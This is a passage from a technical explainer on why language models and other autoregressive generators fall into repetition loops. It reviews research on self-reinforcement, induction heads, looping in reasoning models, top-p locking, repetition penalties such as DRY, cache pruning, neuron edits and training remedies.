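The perplexity of 1.5 for greedy text corresponds to a typical probability of about two-thirds per token, and the 12.4 for human writing to about 8%. Human writing therefore keeps including words to which the model assigns a low probability, while greedy text almost never does. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the most predictable text is not the most natural because people avoid stating the obvious. For the same reason, they doubt that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

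### Each repeat makes the next one likelier

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rose each time GPT-2 repeated it. Xu and colleagues measured this self-reinforcement systematically. With the sentence "I love oranges", for example, they recorded the probability of "oranges" after "I love", then after "I love oranges. I love", and so on, adding one copy of the sentence each time.

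They did this for 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, repeating each one 100 times. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than at first, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The share of tokens that were also the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would pick, rose too.

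Small increases in the probability of each token make a whole sentence much more likely to be repeated. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 50%, a program that samples at random will repeat the whole sentence about once in 1,000 attempts. It will do so 35% of the time if the probability is 90% per token, and 90% of the time if it is 99%.

Sentences that were already likely gained the most probability from being repeated. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it produces likely sentences and always picks the most probable next word. Random sampling tends to produce less likely sentences, which gain less from a repeat, and it can also pick a word other than the most probable one.

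However, Xu and colleagues put the first copy into the context themselves, so their experiment shows how a loop strengthens but does not explain why a model first repeats an earlier sentence.

### Does repetitive training data cause it?

Zihao Fu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the cause lies in language itself. They pointed to words with a high inflow, which is the sum of a word's probabilities after every possible preceding word. In the earlier toy model with three tokens, A follows B with probability 0.6 and follows C with probability 1, so A's inflow is 1.6. B's inflow is 0.6 and C's is 0.8. A text that keeps returning to A has many chances to repeat whatever followed A before. Xu and colleagues point out that this analysis treats a language model as if it used only the previous word, whereas self-reinforcement depends on much more of the context.

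Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked instead at how much the training text repeats itself. Their main measure is the share of word pairs in a text that are repeats:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different word pairs) / (number of word pairs)

"The cat sat on the cat sat on" has seven pairs of adjacent words, four of them distinct, so its score is 1 − 4/7, or 43%.

The researchers took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and medical papers. They sorted each collection by this repetition score, divided it into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. In every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The models' text also scored more than ten times as high as the text they were trained on.

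Repetitive documents may also differ from others in subject and style, so the sorting alone can't show that repetition was the cause. Li and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 on a complete collection but hid many repeated phrases from its attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier words. The network had to predict what came next without those phrases. For comparison, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the results for Wikitext-103, where human-written text scores 3.6%.

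| Training | Repeated word pairs in greedy output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |

As the last column shows, a model that can't learn from repetition predicts real text less well, because real text repeats itself. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs and found that almost half were grammatical, about a quarter concerned the subject of the article, and the rest were set expressions such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, its probability for the subject words dropped noticeably, but its probabilities for the others barely changed. The model had apparently learned to copy words that belong to the topic, which is a sensible way to predict an article that keeps mentioning the same general or crater.

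Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies worked because they reduced what models learn from repetition. For example, Fu and colleagues' remedy merges high-inflow word pairs into single tokens, which lowered the repetition score from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the repeated pairs among them lowered it almost as much, to 43.6%, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4%.

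Another remedy, ScaleGrad, provides weaker evidence. It discourages a model during training from predicting words already in the context, and it reduced the score to 12.5%. Applying it only to repeated words gave a score of 17.5%. Applying it to the same number of randomly chosen words still roughly halved the original score, to 23.0%, so repetition in the data can't be the only reason ScaleGrad works.

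The experiment with hidden phrases also doesn't show whether loops come from the data or the network. It kept the training text the same and changed whether the network could learn to use earlier copies of a phrase, so the result is equally good evidence that loops depend on a copying mechanism inside the network.

### How one accidental repeat becomes a loop

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a model has written "The river rises in the hills." and happens to begin its next sentence with "The river", an induction head makes "rises" more likely to follow.

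1. The induction head finds the earlier "river" and raises the probability of "rises", which followed it.
2. If the model writes "rises", the head finds the earlier "rises" and promotes "in". The copying continues in this way to the full stop.
3. The earlier full stop came just before the second "The river". The head therefore promotes "The", and a third copy begins.

The sentence has seven tokens, counting the full stop, and from then on each token matches the one seven places earlier. Zhang and Gilpin's copying program for chaotic systems ends in a cycle for the same reason.

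Other parts of the network usually outweigh the head. Otherwise, a text would loop whenever two sentences began the same way. But the head's influence can grow with each copy. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens in proportion to the weights it computes for them. Suppose a matching place has a weight of 10 and all the other tokens together have a weight of 90. One match then receives 10% of the attention, but ten matches receive 100/190, or 53%, if the other weights stay the same. Since all ten point to the same next word, this could explain at least part of the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured.

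Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, searched for such components in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They fed it random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated four times, and selected the heads that attended most strongly to the earlier copy of the token that would come next. Because the sequences were random, a head couldn't score well by predicting sensible text.

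They also searched for repetition neurons, which Hiraoka and Inui had described earlier. They collected 1,000 texts in which the model had begun to repeat itself, and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity in the next 30. Switching off the neurons whose activity rose most made the model's output less repetitive, so at least some of them contribute to the repetition rather than only responding to it.

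The same components also help the model recognise patterns. Doan and colleagues showed the model ten labelled letter strings, some with a pattern (such as XHXH) and some without (such as ZEWF), and asked it to label another. Switching off three or more induction heads reduced its recognition of the patterned strings by more than 75%. Switching off repetition neurons near the output also seriously impaired performance, but switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetition with little loss of performance. Doan and colleagues suggest that the induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which reproduce it.

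The explanations from data and from the network are therefore easy to combine. Training on repetitive text teaches the network to copy, and the components that do the copying can then get stuck copying the model's own output. Vera Zúñiga cites two results that directly connect training data to induction heads. Danny Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads. Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox found in 2026 that induction heads form only if word pairs recur often enough in the training text.

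### The same training text, but different loops

If the training text alone determined how models repeat themselves, models trained on the same text should do so in similar ways. Vera Zúñiga's census of greedy decoding with a two-token context is a limited test of this. He started each of the 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens. Eight of the models tended to end on a single repeated token, and in those eight at least 30% of the starts did so.

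Several of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The table compares four of similar size, with 125 to 169 million weights.

| Model | Starts ending on a token that repeats itself | Starts ending at the most common endpoint | Most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 43% | 43% | line break |
| GPT-Neo | 5% | 46% | "side" |
| RWKV | 0% | 47% | line break |
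| Mamba | 0% | 57% | "The" |

Pythia and RWKV reached a line break about equally often, but the most probable continuation was another line break in Pythia and something else in RWKV. The contrast also held in larger models. GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights reached a line break from 59% of its starts, but only 4% ended on a repeating token. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text influences which token the paths reach, while some other property of the model determines whether that token repeats.

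He could not identify that property. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers from the same laboratory, so a difference between transformers and other designs can't be the whole answer. The models also differ in their tokens, their training schedules and the order of their data.

The census also tested Fu and colleagues' idea. The models went to common tokens rather than to tokens with an unusually high inflow for their frequency. In 12 of 13 models, the most common endpoint was among the top tenth of tokens for inflow, but common words usually have a high inflow. When Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow typically ranked below the middle.

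The results apply to very short contexts. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, paths that ended on a self-repeating token disappeared in four of six models. Adding nine tokens of fixed text before the two tokens could also change a model's category. With so little context, an induction head has almost nothing to search, so the census is weak evidence about loops of whole sentences. It also compares only finished models, and Vera Zúñiga stresses that it can't refute an experiment like Li and colleagues', in which the researchers changed the training. Only one of the families trained on the Pile had a dominant repeating token, so the contrast may be peculiar to Pythia.

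### Reasoning models that get stuck

Looping became less common as developers trained models to follow instructions, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In these chains, the model often returns to earlier material for legitimate reasons, such as restating the problem, checking a calculation or abandoning one approach for another.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Each model wrote 20 answers per problem, of up to about 30,000 tokens each. They counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. A looser criterion, ten tokens appearing ten times, mostly added answers that reused a mathematical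 expression for good reasons.

Most of the models were students, meaning they were trained on answers written by a larger model, the teacher. This method is called distillation. OpenThinker3 learned from QwQ-32B, and the distilled Qwen models learned from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Answers that loop under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion weights | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
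| QwQ, 32 billion (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |

OpenThinker3 looped more often than its teacher, QwQ. If it had learned QwQ's probabilities perfectly, it would loop as rarely as QwQ does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that much of the looping comes from errors in what it learned. OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest third of problems, compared with 13% for the easiest third.

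The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated remarks about how they were going to present it. They reached this stage more often on easy problems, so they had more chances to get stuck there.

### Why a student may loop more than its teacher

Pipis and colleagues offer two explanations for how learning errors lead to loops. One starts from a choice between a step that is hard to learn and one that is easy. Suppose that at a difficult point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and rereads the problem 30% of the time. There are five equally common such situations, each with a different correct step, and the student can't tell them apart.

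Across all five situations, each correct step makes up 70%/5, or 14%, of the teacher's choices, while rereading the problem makes up 30%. A student that can't distinguish the situations does best in training by reproducing these shares. Under greedy decoding, the teacher always takes the correct step and the student always rereads. If rereading leaves the student in the same position, it will reread again.

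Their Proposition 3.1 states this in general form. Let p be the probability of the easy action and n the number of situations the student can't distinguish. If the student gives probability q₀ to the easy action and qᵢ to each hard one, its average training loss is

L = −p · ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · Σ ln qᵢ

The loss is smallest when q₀ = p and every other qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The easy action is then the student's most probable action whenever n exceeds (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.3 that threshold is 2.33, so three indistinguishable situations are enough.

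To test the idea, the researchers trained a transformer with about 85 million weights to find its way through small maps. Each map has a starting point connected to a hub, from which five separate paths lead out. The transformer receives a list of the connections and a goal at the end of one path. In the training examples, a walker moves one step towards the goal 70% of the time and jumps back to the start 30% of the time. The difficult choice is at the hub, because every other point has only one way forward. Earlier research had found that ordinary next-token training fails to teach transformers this choice.

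A network that guesses at the hub should give each path 14% and the jump back 30%. On maps where each path was four steps long, the trained network behaved much as predicted. Under greedy decoding it often moved back and forth between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of the tests, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were two steps long, the network learned to choose the right one, and the loops almost vanished. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the networks.)

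In another version, the walkers in the training examples sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, a network trained on these examples reached the goal in 72% of tests but took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a network that had learned the probabilities perfectly. Randomness got the trained network out of loops but did not improve its poor choice at the hub.

The second explanation applies even when no choice is hard. In other training examples, the walker picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it had not found the goal. A perfect learner would give each path a 20% probability. The trained network came close, but it tended to give slightly higher probabilities to the same paths each time it returned to the start. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so even a tiny difference kept the network following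 the same wrong path. It visited its most frequent path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests. With some randomness in decoding, it reached the goal in about 99%.

The network's second most probable option at the hub stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picks that option, so the network's preferences did not come only from copying its earlier choices. When the researchers changed the training examples so that walkers slightly avoided paths they had already tried, the network stopped repeating paths under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

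They also reproduced self-reinforcement on these maps by adding one endless loop between the start and the hub to every 1,000 training examples. This had little effect on the network's early choices, but after several visits to the hub, the probability of jumping back climbed towards 1. A few repetitive documents in a language model's training data might have a similar effect, because a context full of repeats resembles those documents more than anything else.

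Real reasoning is harder to divide into steps, but some of the looping answers fit these explanations. In one AIME problem, the letters A to L form six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student, the smaller OpenThinker3 model, kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. When QwQ took over just before the final loop, it didn't get stuck. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ's 50 continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7 contained an important insight, compared with one of the student's 50.

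In another problem, the student made a mistake in a test for divisibility, noticed a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. QwQ corrected the mistake in all 50 of its continuations at the same temperature, and the student corrected it in 19. Later in that answer, the student got stuck again while listing sums of three digits, and QwQ got stuck too when it continued greedily from there. By then the context was full of confused and repetitive reasoning, so a model may be able to fall into a loop without making errors of its own if the text it continues is bad enough.

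### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models of the same family, but *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant relationship between size and looping. Its test, LoopBench, has 700 problems designed to produce loops. Three of its seven tasks require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are puzzles, such as working out who is lying in a circle of people who make claims about one another.

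Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. At a temperature of 0.6, the distilled 7-billion-weight Qwen model looped on 62% of LoopBench but only 6.7% of the 2025 AIME problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of 2025, looped on about 5% of LoopBench with reasoning enabled, and nearly all of those loops were numerical.

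Counting the two kinds of loop separately removes much of the disagreement about size. The table shows the results for two families at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
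| Qwen3, 14 billion | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

In both families, larger models had fewer statement loops, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. But in Qwen3, numerical loops became more common with size and cancelled out the improvement. Differences between families were also much larger than differences within them, so pooling all the models can easily hide the effect of size.

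Some numerical loops may not be failures. One published problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so the correct decimals are 700 zeros, which would count as a loop if the model writes one digit per token. A larger model might score worse on such a problem because it is better at completing the calculation.

The two studies also used different settings. Pipis and colleagues report how model sizes compared under greedy decoding, while Duan and colleagues always used some randomness and, for the open models, a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. Other evidence mostly supports an effect of size. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems and found that larger models returned less often to a line of reasoning they had already rejected. Li and colleagues found that repetition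 in Meta's older OPT models fell sharply up to 6.7 billion weights but improved little after that, and the 66-billion-weight model still repeated itself a lot.

Small open models still looped in late 2026 research. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that, under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose but in 21% of its structured output, such as lists and computer-readable data. For Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 7% and 16%. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that the longest chains of thought from the newer Qwen3.5-4B were also the most repetitive, and many were loops. The chains were longest and most repetitive on the tasks where the model did worst, so the extra text wasn't helping.

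### Circling in meaning before wording

A reasoning model can stop making progress long before it repeats a sentence exactly. Duan and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity for each sentence of an answer and sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar activity. In the looping answers they present, the model began to move through the same few groups in a regular order while the wording was still changing. At this stage, the model typically writes that it will try a new approach or that it may have misread the problem, but then produces another version of an earlier attempt.

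Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe" were unusually common just before a statement loop began, and the network attended more to earlier uses of them. Duan and colleagues consider this attention a cause of the loop. It could instead be a symptom, since a model that can't solve a problem is likely to write such words more often.

They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the internal activity typical of loops and tested whether it could detect loops early. Across eight models, it flagged between 64% and 76% of statement loops before the wording began to repeat, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also gave false alarms for 24% to 34% of answers that never looped. Most of these loops therefore have a detectable early stage, but similar activity doesn't always lead to a loop.

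Experiments with edited networks also suggest that exact repetition can be a late symptom of a different problem, such as failing to recall an answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that changing individual neurons removed many word-for-word loops. On difficult factual questions, however, models with 26 and 31 billion weights often kept correcting themselves without reaching an answer. Even after the edit, one generated thousands of tokens, including the words "I am looping", without recalling the title of a television episode.

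## Why is a loop hard to leave, and what breaks it?

A loop ends as soon as the model produces a token that doesn't continue it. Under random sampling, even a small chance of such a token at each step should eventually end the loop, yet nearly all the loops in Kwon and Zou's texts ran to the token limit. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Yichuan Chen and Xin Wang calculate how long a loop is likely to last once a model has repeated a phrase several times.

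### The probability of one more copy

While a loop lasts, the context is completely predictable. It consists of the opening text and a known number of copies of one phrase, so the sampler gives each next token of the loop a definite probability. Multiplying these probabilities across the phrase gives Q, the probability of completing one more copy. If Qₙ is its value after n copies, the probability of at least m further copies is

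Qₙ · Qₙ₊₁ · … · Qₙ₊ₘ₋₁

If Q stays the same, the average number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q). With Q = 0.99, the loop lasts for another 99 copies on average. A ten-token sentence has a Q of 0.99 when each token has a probability of 99.9%. At 99% per token, Q is about 0.90 and the average falls to about nine copies.

Q usually rises as the copies accumulate, because of self-reinforcement, so a loop can last forever even if leaving is always possible. Suppose the chance of leaving is 1/4 at the first copy, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The probability of never leaving is then 3/4 · 8/9 · 15/16 · … = 1/2. If the chances were instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would shrink slowly enough that the loop would be certain to end.

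Chen and Wang measured these probabilities in 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They put up to 200 copies of a sentence in the context and recorded the probability the model gave each token. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving the loop under plain sampling was about one in ten per copy for Llama-3.2-3B and about one in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B.

### How top-p sampling removes the exit

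Top-p sampling can make a loop impossible to leave, because it discards every alternative once the loop's next token has a probability of at least p (90% when p = 0.9). Chen and Wang call such a position locked. This rule holds for any p above one half. If every position in the repeated phrase stays locked, only the token limit can end the loop.

A low temperature makes locking easier if the program applies it before top-p. Temperature T raises the odds of one token against another to the power 1/T. At T = 0.7, with only two possible tokens, an original probability of about 0.823 (odds of 4.66 to 1) becomes 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1). If the remaining probability is split among several tokens, the position can lock at an even lower original probability. Some programs, including the widely used llama.cpp, apply top-p first, so temperature doesn't affect which positions lock.

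Chen and Wang tested 150 phrases on each model and counted a phrase as locked if every token was locked throughout the last ten copies. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the phrases were locked under top-p 0.9, while none were locked under plain sampling.

Loops can also last without locks. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists, of up to 3,000 tokens. Under the developers' recommended settings, 59 of Qwen's texts and 54 of Llama's looped until the limit. When the researchers kept the temperature at 0.6 but removed the other restrictions, nothing could lock, yet 53 and 40 texts still looped to the limit, because a tiny chance of leaving a loop makes little difference over a few thousand tokens. At a temperature of 1, the numbers fell to 24 and 0.

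### Penalties that stop growing

Many programs discourage repetition by subtracting a penalty from the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Subtracting d from a token's score divides its odds by e^d if its competitors aren't penalized. With top-p at 0.9, a penalty of 1 raises the locking point from odds of 9 to 1 (90%) to about 24 to 1 (96.1%), and a penalty of 3 raises it to 99.45%. The loop's tokens still lock if self-reinforcement raises their probabilities past the new locking point.

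A penalty on repeated tokens can always break a loop if it keeps growing and the model gives some probability to tokens it has not yet used. A presence penalty doesn't grow, because it is the same however often a token has appeared. A frequency penalty grows with each appearance, but many programs count only the last 64 tokens. If a phrase of 16 different tokens is looping, each token appears only four times in that window, so a penalty of 0.5 per appearance never exceeds 2.

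| Sampling rule | Phrases still locked, range across the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 71–100% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 89–100% |
| Top-p 0.9, presence penalty of 1 | 19–100% |
| Top-p 0.9, frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Top-p 0.9, frequency penalty over the whole text | 0% |

The frequency penalty works against locks, but it also penalises words that any text has to reuse. With a penalty of only 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43% of the list items its prompts requested, down from 66%.

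*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, by Aristotelis Lazaridis and colleagues, reports similar damage from a penalty that rescales scores. At a strength of 1.30, a Gemma 4 model wrote the made-up command "writable!" where the program needed the Rust command "writeln!" again. Of 30 attempts at the program, 22 ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. The same setting turned a standard refusal into "I cannot help with thus".

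### A blind spot in DRY

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises repeated passages rather than repeated words. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released it in 2024, and he and his colleagues describe it in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). Before each token, the program finds the longest earlier passage that matches the end of the text and that the token would extend. In llama.cpp's version, if the match is M tokens long and M is at least 2, the penalty is

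0.8 · 1.75^(M − 2)

This penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and about 70 for ten, so an ordinary loop soon becomes practically impossible.

But some text should repeat, such as the speaker labels in a script. DRY therefore stops counting a match when it reaches a "sequence breaker", by default a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang noticed that this also limits the penalty on loops full of such marks. If the longest stretch without a breaker has g tokens, a match cannot exceed g − 1 tokens, however many copies the model has written. The penalty stops at 4.3 when g = 6 but can reach 13.1 when g = 8, which is usually enough to break a lock.

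To test this, they inserted a colon after every g tokens in ordinary sentences. Of the phrases that locked under top-p alone, 61% stayed locked with DRY at g = 6, but only 0.2% did at g = 8. When they inserted semicolons instead, which are not breakers, DRY removed every lock. When six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had g of 7 or less. In one comparison, loops with g of 5 or less rose from 70 to 83, so blocking some loops also seemed to push models into others.

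Removing the breakers from DRY eliminated the loops but damaged the formatting. When Qwen3-4B wrote in JSON, a common data format, the share of its outputs that a computer could read fell from 31% to 18%.

Chen and Wang instead added a rule that ignores breakers and penalizes a token based on how often it has already followed the same sequence of 24 tokens. The penalty is 0.8 after two such occurrences and triples with each further one, to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. They tested the rule both alongside DRY's original penalty and in place of it. The loop counts below come from 1,800 structured texts generated by five models, and the other results come from Qwen3-4B.

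| Method | Texts with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | Accuracy on 500 maths problems | Requested copying completed, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 126 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 29 |
| DRY and count rule | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 18 |
| Count rule alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 76 |

The combination removed most of the remaining loops, and the rest ended after a few copies. It didn't restore the accuracy lost to DRY, which penalizes even very short repeats, because a mathematical derivation has to repeat its expressions. In one problem, Qwen3-4B derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but answered (a + 5)(a + 2). Across two models and two sets of problems, DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Weidmann and colleagues had found almost no drop in accuracy on easier problems with a 70-billion-weight model, so the effect probably depends on both the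 model and the task.

The count rule alone kept accuracy close to its original level on all four combinations. But on four of the five models, it produced 4 to 7 percentage points fewer of the requested list items than DRY did, and it still interfered when a user wanted a passage copied several times. No sampler can determine from the tokens alone whether a chorus is repeating because the song requires it or because the model is stuck in a loop.

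### Removing the repetition from the model's input

A sampler changes which token the model may write next, but the repeated text stays in the context and continues to influence the model. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes part of that influence. As a transformer writes, it stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache, which its attention heads read. In a loop, some heads concentrate on the most recent copies of the repeated text. Each new copy adds nearly identical entries to the cache, which keeps the heads' attention on those copies.

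LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for signs of a loop: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two signs occur together and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated entries from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens (which usually contain instructions), a sparse sample of the older text, and a little of the recent text.

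The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on prompts designed to cause loops. (Their test is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues.) Under greedy decoding with the complete cache, 93.5% to 100% of the texts looped. With LoopGuard, 1.3% to 2.7% did. Pruning the cache throughout the text, without waiting for signs of a loop, lowered the rate only to 79.8%, so the timing of the pruning matters.

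LoopGuard intervened almost five times per text on average, which suggests that the models often began repeating themselves again after the first intervention. A text counted as a loop only if it ran to nearly the limit of 2,500 tokens, so one that repeated itself for a while and then stopped would not count. The outputs became more varied, but the loop tests don't show whether they were correct. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored 53.6, slightly higher than the complete cache's 50.5. The researchers acknowledge that LoopGuard can miss a model that keeps making the same point in different words.

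### Changing a few neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop the loops permanently by editing the network's weights. They tested four Gemma 4 models, which often looped when listing many facts. In one answer, the smallest, E2B, named 47 constellations, most of them correctly, and then filled places 48 to 88 with "Volans".

The researchers ranked neurons by how much their activity raised the probability of the loop's tokens, then tested edits to those neurons by generating complete answers. Switching off three of the top-ranked neurons in E2B reduced the loops from 13 to 4 in 128 answers. Reversing the output of a single neuron removed all 13.

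That success mostly disappeared on data the researchers hadn't used to choose the neuron. In 96 new answers, the edit reduced the loops only from 6 to 4, because it eliminated five but introduced three. Editing two neurons left one loop, but E2B's lists then covered 70% of the required items instead of 80%.

Edits to the other three models ranged from three neurons to 1,062, and in one model the researchers disabled three larger components called experts. Across all four models, loops in new answers fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. In some models but not others, the selected edits clearly reduced loops more than equally large edits to randomly chosen components. The ranking of neurons varied between loops in the same model, so there is little evidence for a single "loop neuron". The endless self-correction in the two largest models often remained after the edits.

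### Training a language model to stop repeating

Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in a paper published in 2020, changes the goal of training. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct next token a high probability. Unlikelihood training also penalises it for giving high probability to certain wrong ones. If x is the correct token, and c stands for each other token that has already appeared in the context, the loss is

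L = −ln p(x) − α · Σ ln(1 − p(c))

where α sets the strength of the second part. A wrong repeat with a probability of 10% adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 90% adds 2.3. The training therefore pushes hardest against the repeats that greedy decoding would choose. In a second version, the model writes a continuation of its own and the penalty applies to phrases that it repeats there, so the model learns from its own dreams.

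After measuring self-reinforcement, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed a method to train models directly against it. They took a sentence from the training data, repeated it many times, and trained the model to make each token less likely in every copy than in the one before. Suppose the target is half the previous probability, and each token of a ten-token sentence starts at 80%. The model then has about an 11% chance of producing another complete copy. At the next copy, each token is at 40%, and the chance falls to about 0.01%. Ordinary training data rarely repeats a sentence dozens of times, so it gives the model little guidance about how to respond when one does repeat.

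A newer method, Final Token Preference Optimization, trains a model to prefer a different token at the points where its own loops begin. Lazaridis and colleagues compared it with their neuron edits on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 prompts and a detector for repeated passages. The original model looped in 181 answers, the edited model in 104 and the retrained model in none.

Many of the repaired answers still didn't finish. Of the 181 prompts that had caused loops, the retrained model ended its answer naturally on 68 and ran to the token limit on the other 113. The result also depended on stopping the training early. After the model had trained on every example once, the same detector found loops in 26 of its 400 answers, and its scores dropped sharply on six of seven general tests.

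### Video that drifts

A video model can fail without repeating an exact sequence. In *FreqForcing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe colours that drift, motion that dies away and eventually the collapse of the picture. The loss of motion resembles an approach to a fixed point. A penalty on repeated tokens does not help a model that predicts continuous values, so most remedies change how the model responds to its own errors.

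Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, moves training gradually from teacher forcing to free running. At each step, the program feeds the model either the real previous value or the model's own prediction, choosing the prediction more often as training proceeds. This exposes the model to its own mistakes, but the target is still whatever came next in the real data, even if that doesn't fit what the model has just generated.

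Suppose, for example, that half the training texts are "hot tea" and half are "cold milk", and the program replaces the first word with the model's own choice half the time. Even if the model chooses "hot" and "cold" equally often, as in the data, its choice is unrelated to the text that supplies the second word, so it will sometimes be trained to continue "hot" with "milk". "Tea" will follow "hot" in only 75% of the training steps that start with "hot", although it always does in the data, so a model that learns these steps perfectly will learn the wrong probabilities.

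Adding noise to the real inputs is simpler. The model has to predict the correct next value from a slightly wrong current one, so it learns to reduce errors. For a predictor that multiplies its input x by a weight w, noise with variance σ² changes the average squared error to

(y − w · x)² + σ² · w²

where y is the correct value. The second term is a penalty on large weights, the same kind that stabilised Lu and colleagues' reservoirs.

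But too much noise creates a new error. Suppose a value never changes within a sequence but varies between sequences with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correct weight is 1, but with noise of variance 0.01, the best weight in training is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In free running, the value would therefore fade to the average, like the pendulum that lost 1% of its swing at each step.

### Training on the model's own video

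*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a video model generate a complete clip from its own earlier frames during training. It then adjusts the model based on the whole clip, for example by bringing its videos closer to those of a larger model. The training doesn't require each generated frame to match a particular real one, so it avoids the mismatched targets of scheduled sampling.

To avoid the slow start of free-running training, Huang and colleagues began with a model that could already generate five-second videos. They also used only four steps to remove the noise from each frame. The final stage took about an hour and a half on 64 high-end processors.

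They compared three kinds of training, all using the same method to adjust the model to match a larger one. The scores come from VBench, an automatic test of video quality and of how well a video matches its description. The model generated each clip either in chunks of three compressed frames or one frame at a time. Generating one frame at a time takes more steps, so errors have more chances to build up.

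| Earlier frames used in training | Score, chunks | Score, single frames | Loss from using single frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.32 | 78.12 | 4.20 |
| Real, with added noise | 82.76 | 80.56 | 2.20 |
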